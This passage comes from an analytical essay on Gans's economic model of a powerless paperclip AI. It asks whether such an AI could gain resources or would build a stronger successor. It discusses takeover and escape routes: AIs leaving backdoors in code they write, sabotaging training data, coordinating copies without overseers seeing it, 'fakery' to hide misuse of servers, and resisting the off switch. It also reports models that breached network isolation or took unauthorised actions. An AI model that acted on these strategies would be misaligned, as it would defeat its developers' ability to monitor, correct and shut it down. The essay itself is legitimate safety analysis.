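But agent 1 can then team up with agents 2, 4 and 6 to defeat the three who threw it out, since four beat three. In Piccione and Razin's main account of stability, this threat is enough to keep the original coalition together, with agent 1 at the top. A strong AI might survive in the same way, by having allies whom its enemies fear, so its position would depend on those allies as well as its own strength.

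Coalitions can also help weak agents. In one of the stable arrangements Piccione and Razin find for eight agents, the top coalition contains agents 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8. Agent 8 is the weakest, but it ranks fifth, above agents 2, 4 and 6. An AI near the bottom might also rise by joining the right group, without buying any strength. Gans's model bans coalitions, so it understates the prospects of a weak AI as well as overstating those of a strong one.

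### Contests that the weaker side can win

Even one against one, the stronger side doesn't always win. Economists often model wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns with a contest success function, a formula that turns the effort on each side into each side's chance of winning. It can also give each side's share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two kinds. If a is the AI's effort and h is the human's, the AI's chance of winning is:

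- in the ratio form, aᵐ / (aᵐ + hᵐ), where a larger m makes an advantage more decisive;
- in the difference form, 1 / (1 + exp(k(h − a))), where k plays a similar role.

In the ratio form, an AI with a = 0 wins nothing if the human makes any effort. In the difference form, with k = 2 and h = 1, the same AI's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. The table gives the AI's chances against a human effort of 1, with the jungle rule for comparison.

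| AI's effort | Jungle rule | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 3 | Difference form, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 11% | 27% |
| 1 | Neither can take | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 89% | 88% |

The comparison with the jungle is loose, because a and h are amounts of something, such as soldiers or dollars, while strength is a rank. But the jungle rule is close to an extreme version of the ratio form. Hirshleifer points out that as m goes to infinity, the side with the larger force becomes certain to win.

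Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derives both the ratio form and the difference form from axioms, so mathematics alone doesn't tell us which to use. The choice depends on the kind of conflict. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit a battle under nearly ideal conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference form suits a conflict with places to hide, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted.

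An AI on one company's server, with an administrator who can see everything it does, is closer to the first case. An AI with copies on machines in several countries, whose owners don't know the copies are there, is closer to the second. In human conflicts, a firm that never answers a lawsuit can expect to lose by default, as in the ratio form, but a candidate who spends nothing on an election will usually still get some votes.

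The 12% shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on k and on the units of effort. With k = 0.5 it would be 38%, and with k = 5 less than 1%. If we measured the same human effort in half-dollars instead of dollars, h would be 2, and without a matching change in k the AI's chance would fall to about 2%. The ratio form doesn't depend on units, and *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of difference forms that can avoid this dependence too.

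A bigger difficulty is that Hirshleifer's reasons for giving the idle side a share are mostly about defence. A country that surrenders may keep something because the conqueror can't find it all, or because collecting it is too much trouble. That doesn't explain why someone who has nothing and does nothing should win an eighth of other people's property. The difference form is therefore more convincing for an AI trying to keep something it already has. Poor information can also help a thief, such as when guards fall asleep, but the thief still has to make some effort.

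If the AI did have a 12% chance of taking something, it might not need much luck. In the earlier example, it was stuck only because it lacked 0.1 to pay the entry cost, so one successful theft of slightly more than that would get it started. With five independent attempts, it would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that it can try again after failing. If its owner switches it off after the first failure, its chance remains 12%.

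The two forms also differ on whether an agent would choose to remain at zero. Hirshleifer shows that peace can't be an equilibrium under the ratio form, because if neither side makes any effort and they split the prize, either could win all of it with the smallest possible effort. Under the difference form, a tiny effort brings only a tiny gain, so both sides may do best to leave each other alone.

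One side may also give up while the other fights. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing and still gets 6.7% of the prize. Ewerhart, in *A typology of military conflict based on the Hirshleifer contest*, finds that the model always has exactly one equilibrium, which may be peace, submission, insurgency or war. An AI with a modest use for resources could have good reason to stay at zero and accept what it gets. The paperclip AI, which has unlimited use for resources, is more like the side that values the prize at 400.

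Contest models also show roughly how much coalitions matter. Suppose the AI's effort is 2 and it faces ten people who each make an effort of 1. Under the difference form with k = 2, it has an 88% chance of winning against any one of them. If they pool their efforts, h is 10 and its chance falls to about one in nine million. Under the ratio form with m = 1, its chance falls less, from 67% to 17%. An AI at zero has a 12% chance against one person under the difference form, but only about two chances in a billion against all ten together.

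## Whether a powerless AI would build a stronger one

In the second half of his paper, Gans assumes that the AI can no longer increase its own strength. To gain more, it must switch on another AI, which may turn against it just as the paperclip AI was supposed to turn against us. Gans concludes that a paperclip AI clever enough to see this risk would leave the other AI switched off.

### Two assumptions about self-improvement

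Gans makes two assumptions, A1 and A2. A1 is that an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals. His reason is specialisation, an idea he takes from Charles Babbage's writing of 1832. A paperclip AI might make one specialist to turn wood products into suitable metal and another to attack and pull down buildings for their metal. Gans counts the first job as research and the second as accumulating power.

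Assumption A2 is that improving power requires power-accumulation capabilities. Given both assumptions, an AI that wants more strength has to build and activate a power-accumulation AI, because a research AI can't also accumulate power.

Gans's case for A1 doesn't quite establish it. A1 says that building a specialist is the only way for an AI to gain power, and his argument needs that to be true. But he grants that an AI could accumulate power on its own, and argues that a specialist would do it faster and to a higher level. The benefits of specialisation therefore show only that specialists are the quickest route. If the paperclip AI could gain the same power by itself at a tenth of the speed, it could do so without building a dangerous specialist.

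### The AI's own control problem

Gans's definition of a control problem does not require the creator to be human. The creator could be a paperclip AI at s = 0 that is considering whether to activate a power-accumulation AI as its offspring.

The parent and its offspring have different interests, since the parent wants paperclips and the offspring wants strength. For a control problem to arise, the offspring must also want more than the total held by everyone ranked at or below its parent. If the parent has zero strength, nobody ranks below it and that total is zero, so the offspring meets this condition if it wants anything. It also becomes stronger than its parent as soon as it gains any strength. A parent with zero strength therefore has a control problem with practically any offspring that can become stronger and doesn't share its goal.

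It follows that, under A1 and A2, no AI other than a power-accumulation AI will activate one (Proposition 3). In the proof, the offspring cares only about strength, so it puts everything it gets into becoming stronger and returns nothing. Its parent is weaker and can't make it share. Gans adds that a rule forcing the offspring to hand over whatever it doesn't use wouldn't help, because it would use everything. The parent would end up with no paperclips, but it can make some by not activating the offspring, so it abstains.

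The argument requires only that the offspring rob its parent, not that it conquer the world, so Gans doesn't need the conditions of Proposition 2 here. The result also doesn't restrict people. In his 2018 column, Gans suggests that the greater risk is an old-fashioned one, a human who deliberately creates an AI to acquire power and succeeds.

### Why research AIs are exempt

The paperclip AI can still activate research AIs. A research AI doesn't accumulate power, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI also won't secretly build a power-accumulation AI, because Proposition 3 applies to it too. Gans therefore expects a paperclip AI to improve at making paperclips but not at taking resources.

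That requires a clear line between research and power, which is hard to draw. Suppose the paperclip AI asks a research AI to find flaws in the software that banks use. The research AI writes a report and stops. It has taken nothing and gained no strength, and its only goal is to find more flaws. But the paperclip AI now knows how to rob a bank. Gans could reply that, under A2, the ability to find these flaws counts as a power-accumulation capability, whatever the paperclip AI calls it. Even so, the danger in Proposition 3 comes from an offspring that grows strong and keeps what it gains, and a specialist that only writes reports doesn't do that.

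### How much depends on the zero

An offspring threatens a parent with a strength of 0.3 only if its own strength grows past 0.3. Gans answers that the offspring would reach maximum strength under the conditions of Proposition 2, and that anyone who predicts a paperclip apocalypse must already accept those conditions.

Suppose they fail. For example, say everyone holds an equal share of resources totaling 1, and reaching strength y requires spending 2y². An offspring that spends everything it takes on strength can grow stronger until the 2y² it must spend equals the y it has taken, at y = 0.5. It would take everything from a parent with strength 0.3, but a parent with strength 0.6 would be safe.

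But a parent at 0.6 also has no use for this offspring, because in the jungle the parent can already take from everyone the offspring could take from. An offspring is worth building as a robber only if it can outrank its parent, and then it can rob its parent too. Gans doesn't make this point, but it suggests that his conclusion depends less on an exact zero than his proof does.

Starting strength also matters a great deal for how much an AI can take without building another. In the same example, the parent at 0.6 takes three-fifths of the world's resources on its first day. Proposition 3 may imply that it won't rise further, but it can still use the strength it has. By Proposition 1, an AI that starts stronger than every human takes everything at once and needs no offspring, so its reluctance to create a rival would not protect anyone.

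### What a powerless AI has to lose

The proof also has a gap that Gans doesn't discuss. The paperclip AI abstains because abstaining gives it a positive number of paperclips. But an AI at s = 0 keeps only what stronger agents leave it, and almost everyone is stronger. If people want more of the resource, one of them will take the AI's wire right away, and the AI will make no paperclips whether it abstains or builds the offspring. Proposition 3 then no longer follows, because the AI loses nothing by building.

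It would help the AI if humans were satiated, because people who already have all they can use would not take its wire. The model requires some limit on human appetites in any case. But satiation protects only what the AI already holds, and the AI starts with nothing in a world where, by this stage of the paper, people hold everything. Somebody would have to give it some wire, and the jungle model does not allow gifts.

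Gans's earlier stock of unclaimed resources could supply the wire if we put it back into the model. The humans would also have to be satiated, since hungry humans would take whatever the AI gathered. The AI could then gather what nobody holds and make paperclips undisturbed. But such a world has more of the resource than people can use, so the paperclip AI would pose little threat until it had used up the surplus.

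A more realistic repair is to assume that someone enforces property rights. Gans relies on something like this in his conclusion, where he expects powerless AIs to get all their resources through voluntary trade. If the police protect the AI's wire from every human, it can buy metal and make its paperclips. But the police would presumably protect the wire from the offspring too. The proof relies on any strength being more than zero, but an offspring with a strength of 0.01 could now rob its parent only if it could overpower the police. Gans would therefore again need something like the conditions of Proposition 2.

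Norms could protect the AI without a police force. Rubinstein and Yildiz (2022), in *Equilibrium in a civilized jungle*, describe a jungle where strength settles disputes only among agents who can justify their claims. An agent can justify a claim to an object within a group if some ordering ranks that agent as the best suited to it. A weak AI might keep its wire there if no stronger agent could justify a claim to it. But Proposition 3 would hold only if the norms restrained people but not the offspring. Gans would have to assume this, which isn't absurd, since people follow many customs that a machine might ignore.

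### Copying a goal

People find it hard to tell an AI what they value because they can't write it down. The paperclip AI may find this easier because its goal is short and already programmed, and it could perhaps give the same goal to the AI it builds.

Gans answers a version of this objection. He imagines an offspring whose goal is to gain enough power to seize resources, hand them to the paperclip AI and then stop. Once it has finished, it should switch itself off. But switching off is irreversible, and it can't be certain that its parent won't need it again, so it stays on. It also can't be certain that it has enough power, so it gathers more, using resources that its parent would have turned into paperclips. Bostrom's AI has the same problem deciding whether it has made a million paperclips.

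That reply deals with an offspring whose job is to serve its parent, but not with one that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them. If the second kind of offspring steals its parent's wire and makes more paperclips from it, the parent has no reason to object, because their interests are the same, and so there is no control problem.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib gives two reasons why copying an AI's goal into a stronger AI might still go wrong. One is that developers usually reward an AI for what it does itself, so its goal is likely to be "paperclips that I make". If the AI copies that goal into a stronger one, "I" will refer to the stronger AI, and the first AI will have created a competitor. Salib writes of an AI's "fears" and "reasons", but says that readers can take them as metaphors.

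Salib's other reason is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns during training to pursue something that was only correlated with the intended goal. He describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests in a virtual environment. Each chest required a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key let the AI open more chests. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

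A paperclip AI might similarly have learned to care about bending metal. If it trains a stronger AI with the same reward function, the new one may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to care about casting. More paperclips get made, but the first AI considers the metal wasted because it isn't being bent. The first AI can easily copy the reward function, but its learned goals are harder to copy because training scatters them across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

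This argument works well for newly trained successors but less well for exact copies, which inherit the learned goals, whatever they are. Salib replies that copies may still want things for themselves, and that large groups of agents, such as companies and governments, often drift away from what their members want. When Salib posted a shorter version of the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, one commenter proposed deleting each copy after a short time and forbidding copies of copies. This would leave little time for such drift, though it wouldn't remove the risk.

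Salib calls Gans's paper excellent but thinks it relies on two strong assumptions, A1 and the AI's inability to solve the alignment problem (getting a more capable AI to share its maker's goals). His own argument doesn't need A1, but it does need alignment to be roughly as hard for AIs as it is for people. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, drops both assumptions and supposes a superintelligence strong enough to control any sub-agents. He doesn't argue that this is likely. He wants to find reasons a superintelligence might restrain itself, and he calls this a harder case than Gans's because fear of its own offspring can't be one of them. In Gans's terms, Thompson has dropped the zero-strength premise, since his parent AI is never weaker than its offspring.

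### Improving without a successor

An AI might also improve itself and remain the same agent. Gans says he can't settle in his paper whether an AI that reprograms itself can bind the AI it becomes to its original goals. He admits that if it can, his result no longer holds and Proposition 2 applies again.

Salib thinks an AI faces much the same problem whether it builds a successor or edits itself, because either way it has to ask whether the more capable system that results will share its goals. The commenters on his post thought he had overlooked the safer options. An AI could get faster processors, attach a calculator or a search engine, run more copies, or train narrow AIs to use as extensions of itself. It could also make small changes, test each one and keep backups.

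Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk but thought they were less likely to transform what an AI can do. On backups, he replied that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones and would refuse to go back. That seems right if the changed AI controls the backup, but wrong if the original modifies a copy on a separate machine and keeps control of the switch. The improvements also don't have to be transformative to matter here, because an AI kept powerless by a small entry requirement needs only enough improvement to meet it.

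The worry about self-editing has some theoretical support. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents that fall short of perfect rationality in different ways. In its model, imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, but limited knowledge doesn't lead to future misalignment. An AI that knew it optimised imperfectly would have a reason to be careful. But an AI that makes such mistakes may also mistakenly go ahead, whereas Gans's AI abstains because it understands all the implications of improving itself.

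*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. That is true if the improvement leaves the AI's goal unchanged, but Gans and Salib doubt that it would.

### The gamble

Even an AI that shares these doubts might decide to take the risk. Suppose it is certain to get 1 unit of paperclips if it doesn't build a stronger AI. If it does build one, it gets 1,000,000 units with probability p and nothing otherwise. If it values every unit equally, building is worth 1,000,000p units, so it should build whenever p is greater than one in a million.

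Gans never answers this directly. In his proof, the offspring is certain to return nothing, so p is zero and there is no gamble. He comes closest in the Digitopoly post, where he writes that the AI must be "100 percent certain" that it can overcome the control problem. For an AI that values every unit equally, that requirement is too high by a factor of a million.

An AI that cares less about each additional unit needs better odds to build. If it values x units at the square root of x, it builds when p is above one in a thousand. If it values them at x/(x + 1), so that even infinitely many units are worth only twice as much as the first, it builds when p is above about one half. Gans assumes only that more resources never make the AI worse off, so all of these AIs fit his model, and none of them needs certainty. An AI that expects people to take its wire builds whenever p is above zero, because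 its safe option is worth nothing.

The AI could also wait. Salib predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would pause their own improvement until they had solved alignment. Suppose p is 1% today but would be 50% after ten years of research. Waiting is then the better bet as long as the AI has more than a 2% chance of still being able to build a stronger AI after those ten years. But Salib also points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, so an AI that expects to be replaced soon has little reason to wait.

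### Who does the building

Salib's prediction of a pause depends on the order in which AIs become able to recognise the risk of a stronger AI, build one, and align it. He argues that recognising the risk is the easiest of the three, so AIs will see the danger before they can create it. He could point to GPT-4, which explained the risk well but didn't seem very good at machine learning research.

AI systems have since become much better at the second of these. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried and evaluated many kinds of changes, apparently with some success. This doesn't refute Salib, because the new model was far weaker than its maker and couldn't have threatened it. But the AI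 built the model because a user asked it to, without weighing whether a rival would serve its goals.

Gans's argument concerns an AI that decides for itself whether to activate a stronger one. In practice the developer may make that decision, and competition may push developers to go ahead even if they share the AI's worries. Salib thinks AIs could resist such a race better than people can, since there may be only a few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. He also suggests that they could sabotage human research by corrupting data and adding bugs. But an AI that could keep doing this against its developers' wishes would have a good deal of power over them. The AI in Gans's proof has zero strength, so it can decline to build a stronger AI but can't stop its owner from building one.

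## What an AI holds at creation and whether it can keep it

An owner who switches on a new AI also decides what it will have to work with. Gans sets its strength to zero "at the moment of creation", which is easy to identify in the paperclip story because somebody flips a switch. But current AI systems take months to make, and during that time their access ranges from almost nothing to free access to a company's computers.

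### When an AI counts as created

Pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict a very large body of text, is the earliest stage that could count as an AI's creation. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's essay on how it tracks its progress, equates pretraining with the creation of the AI and treats later steps, such as fine-tuning, as ways of drawing out abilities the model already has. Those abilities can be considerable, but a model fresh from pretraining has no tools, users or task, so a strength of zero suits it very well. The rest of Gans's description doesn't fit, because nobody has activated the model or given it a goal.

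Training usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Many of these tasks involve files and software, so a model can have some access to them before its training is finished. It can also gain more access than its developer intended. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because an internal research model had broken through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). OpenAI now requires developers of its frontier models to keep training environments disconnected from the internet.

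The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff start using the model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that its staff use and the public can't. Public release may follow months later or not at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources on the widening gap between what the companies' models can do and how well people can control them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under discussion is to offer the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Such an AI would never be publicly released, so public release couldn't count as its creation.

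The last candidate for what counts as a new AI is a single session. When someone opens a coding assistant, the program loads a finished model, gives it instructions and connects it to some files. Anthropic studied about 400,000 such sessions, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. If each session creates an AI, that sample alone includes about 400,000 of them, and no two had quite the same resources.

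| Moment | What the AI typically has | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Broad abilities, no tools or task | The developer |
| End of all training | Practised skills, perhaps tools inside a sealed environment | The developer |
| First internal deployment | Expert users, company code, computing time, many copies | The developer |
| Public release | Customers and whatever they connect | The developer and the customers, but nobody completely if the model is free to download |
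| Start of a session | One user's instructions, files and accounts | That user or the developer |

A model that has just reached the developer's staff may have better access than it will ever get from the public, so what the AI has doesn't simply grow as it moves down the table. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the most dangerous place to deploy an AI is the data centre where it helps to build its successor. There it could poison the successor's training data or leave holes in the sandboxes (sealed computing environments) that will contain the successor.

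Patel was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a newly trained model to develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to give the public access to the model for at least 90 days before using it this way. Either rule would delay a new AI's most valuable access, which makes sense only if that access is some sort of power.

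For Gans's purposes, the best moment to count as an AI's creation is probably when somebody first gives the finished system a real task, because only then does it have a goal to pursue. But this makes his premise that it starts with zero power harder to defend, since people rarely give an AI a real task without also giving it the means to do it.

### What its owner lends it

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to company figures reported by Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. (An agent here is a copy of a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.) Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning Claude can do most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It says that Claude does none of this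 work fully autonomously.

A new agent at Anthropic can call on 30,000 others, more colleagues than most new employees have, but all of them are closely monitored. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people look at around 50 of the most serious, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Anthropic's control over its agents therefore depends mostly on other software and on how hard that software is to fool.

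Access to code may matter more than the number of agents. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Researchers at OpenAI use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Claude doesn't own the code it writes, but a system that writes most of a company's software has an advantage over outside intruders because it could leave itself a way to regain access.

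Outside the laboratories, users of Anthropic's coding tool spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A coding agent generally works with its user's permissions unless the user restricts it, so it can read any password left in a text file, even if the user probably didn't think of this as sharing the password. Payment tools tend to give narrower access. When OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025, Stripe issued payment tokens that worked for only one seller and up to a set amount, so neither an AI nor a thief could do much with one.

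An AI's users are another possible source of power. OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, a larger audience than any politician has. But ChatGPT can't address them all at once. It answers whoever asks, usually about something unrelated, such as a cake recipe, so it has little opportunity to recruit them. Still, if it slightly favoured one policy in every relevant answer, it might change more opinions than a television campaign, even with no plan and no contact between the conversations.

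These figures come mostly from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Outside inspection has helped, within limits. METR, an independent organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It's fairly clear that a new model inside a leading company has a large endowment, but nobody outside can list its permissions.

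### How many copies the training computers could run

The 30,000 agents may be a small fraction of what a developer could run. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained one AI could then run an enormous number of copies.

Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes. He imagined an AI that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumed that it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. The amount of computation used in training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to adding 5–10% to the world's working-age population. The copies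 could then earn money and rent more computers.

The AIs in Karnofsky's argument are about as capable as people, and their advantage is in numbers. He was replying to people who think an AI could be dangerous only if it were far smarter than us.

His training figure was a guess about the 2030s. A smaller illustration starts with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training and assumes that running the model takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word). The same amount of computing would then produce

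5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹¹) = 1.25 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

If a year of work takes 12 million tokens (100 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours), the total comes to about 100 million worker-years. But agents read long files, reason at length and start again when something fails, so they may need far more tokens. If they need 100 times as many, the total falls to about 1 million worker-years.

Karnofsky's own figure for the compute needed to run a model, 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, gives a result similar to the lower estimate. At that rate, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would run one copy for about 158,000 years without a break, or about 700,000 working years of 2,000 hours. His total of 300 million years is larger only because he assumes 2,000 times as much training compute as this example does.

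A million workers is still a lot, but the calculation overstates how much they could do. Chips often do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model. If they were a tenth as efficient, there would be 100,000 workers instead of a million. Many jobs also can't go faster with more workers. Anthropic itself concedes, according to The Next Web, that even a self-improving AI can't learn what a drug does over decades of use.

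Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, and that this matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. He adds that each instance might work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The sum leaves out that the developer decides whether to run the million potential copies, and the AI has no say. Copying software costs almost nothing, but hardware can't be copied the same way, a difference that *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* discusses. The developer owns or rents the computers and also wants them for paying customers and for training the next model. By the earlier test for lent access, the copies add to the AI's strength only if it can keep them running after the owner objects.

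Karnofsky thinks that even if people were cautious, ran fewer copies, and left most computers to other work, a single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, and earn the money to rent more servers. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks. This is plausible for an AI that is already good at breaking into servers, but it doesn't explain how an AI with zero strength would get its first server.

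### Whether copies would act together

Karnofsky's comparison of AIs with a rival population depends on his explicit assumption that people, for some reason, keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then asks whether those AIs would succeed. A million copies with different aims would be more like an ordinary city than a rival population.

Copies of one model have a lot in common. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counts this as roughly ten minds deciding almost everything. On that view, the values of a few models matter far more than the number of machines running them, because adding copies doesn't add new opinions.

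But copies of the same model can work towards opposite ends. One copy may write a program while another tries to find its mistakes, and two customers suing each other may both use the same assistant. Two perfect copies of Salib's AI that wants "paperclips that I make" would be competitors, even though they think alike. Amodei also notes that copies can act independently on unrelated tasks. Whether they would drop those tasks to serve a shared aim depends on their training, and there is no general reason to expect that they would.

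Copies that share an aim still need a way to coordinate. Agents on one company's platform may be able to leave each other notes in a shared folder, but those working for different customers usually have no contact. They might still coordinate, because copies that reason alike in the same situation tend to reach the same decision, much as two strangers told to meet in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower. That could be enough for a thousand copies to refuse the same kind of order. It's much less useful when copies have to do different things, as in a robbery where one opens the door and another drives.

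Large numbers also make secrecy difficult if each copy's risk of detection is independent of the others'. If each copy that misbehaves has a 1% chance of alerting the developer, a hundred copies have about a 37% chance of all escaping notice, and a thousand have about one chance in 23,000. But copies may all use the same trick, and a monitor that misses it once may miss it every time, in which case a thousand copies are about as likely to escape notice as one.

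The jungle model doesn't handle copies of an AI well. If copies count as separate agents, the model's ban on coalitions stops them from combining their strength. If they could add their strengths together, the difference between zero and almost zero would become very important. A million copies with zero strength still couldn't take anything, but a million with a strength of 0.001 each would have a combined strength of 1,000. They could then match a thousand people acting together in the earlier example, where each person had a strength of 1.

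### No owner in the eyes of the law

The other half of Gans's premise is that a new AI has no special means of protecting what it has. The law offers very little protection because it treats an AI system as property, so the system ordinarily can't own a bank account, sue a thief or hold a lease.

Several American states explicitly deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

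Unlike the infant heir, an AI has no trustees. If it earned money in its owner's account, the owner could spend that money however they liked.

Anyone who knows the secret key to digital currency can spend it without a court's approval. But the AI has to store and use the key on a computer, and the computer's owner can generally look inside, so the owner could copy the key and take the money.

Karnofsky thinks AIs would get around this by finding human allies. An AI could give an ally a profitable invention, and the ally could use the proceeds to rent servers in his own name. The law would then protect the servers as his, but it would also protect him if he changed his mind and switched them off. The AI would therefore need to keep him loyal through threats, payment or friendship. Many people, including drug dealers, keep their partners loyal without enforceable contracts, but drug dealers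 also have ways of discouraging theft that a new AI may lack.

### The off switch

An even simpler reason to set an AI's defensive strength to zero is that its owner controls the computers and can stop the program, cancel its passwords or delete the model. An AI may have good reason to prevent this. Gans discusses a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets a person keep the off switch because it shares her interests and she may know something it doesn't. He objects that this assumes the control problem away. A paperclip AI's interests conflict with its owner's, so it would want to disable the switch, but it wouldn't necessarily have any way to reach it.

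Developers have shown that they can stop their systems. OpenAI paused work in September, and Anthropic suspended some training and cybersecurity tests earlier in 2026 after its agents took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the changes the company made. Both companies halted valuable work on systems they still wanted to use, so whatever power those systems had was not enough to keep the work going against their owners' wishes.

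This is good evidence for a low defensive strength, but it is biased because people can switch off only the copies they know about, and a successful escape wouldn't appear in the record of successful pauses. Karnofsky suggests that a large population of AIs might create "fakery" to make a company's servers seem busy with the company's work while they were really serving the AIs. People would then see no reason to switch the AIs off.

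The owner may also lose control of a copy without the AI doing anything. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't later delete every copy, and the same would be true if someone stole the model. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their systems and could take what it really wanted. That is a second-hand account of a suspicion, so it doesn't establish that anyone has stolen a model. But if someone did, the developer would immediately be unable to shut down the stolen copy, even if the AI had never learned to defend itself, although the new owner could still shut it down.

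### Protection from people who depend on it

The owner of a useful AI can have an off switch and still hesitate to use it because shutting the AI down would be expensive, much as people would hesitate to pull a fire alarm if each pull cost a million dollars.

Anthropic's staff estimate that its best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. Self-reported gains are probably too high, but even a doubling would be hard to give up. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, so if Anthropic switched off its best model, it would slow its research and give its rivals an advantage. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already fear that executives will put commercial interests first, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic says it will slow down or delay releases when it has to, even at a loss. Its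 pauses partly support that claim, but nobody knows whether it would pause for a year.

Users can protect a system too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users liked GPT-4o's warm manner, and some regarded it as a friend. They complained so much that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI reversed its decision even though GPT-4o had no money, rights or plan and, as far as anyone knows, its outputs hadn't prompted users to complain.

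The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so in February despite further protests. The company had given its customers time to move to newer models, and most had. By then, OpenAI said, only about 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

GPT-4o's defenders could delay its removal but not prevent it, and OpenAI set the date. An AI that tried to keep its supporters might have done better. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would go to serious trouble to protect a model, that would be 1,200 people, and some of them might have jobs that would let them help it.

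GPT-4o's case is also unusual because its supporters wanted that particular model. A company that relies on AI to answer its phones mostly wants the phones answered, so it will resist losing the service but may happily replace one model with another. This kind of dependence protects AI systems as a group but does little for any one of them. It would still help an AI whose replacement shared its goals.

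### Giving AIs the right to own things

Salib and Goldstein think an AI's weak defence, treated so far as a safety feature, may be a danger. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people should give sufficiently capable, goal-seeking AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

They compare the relationship between people and such an AI to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. The AI knows that people can switch it off or change its goals, and it has no legal way to protect itself, so it has a reason to strike first. People who understand this have a reason to strike before it does.

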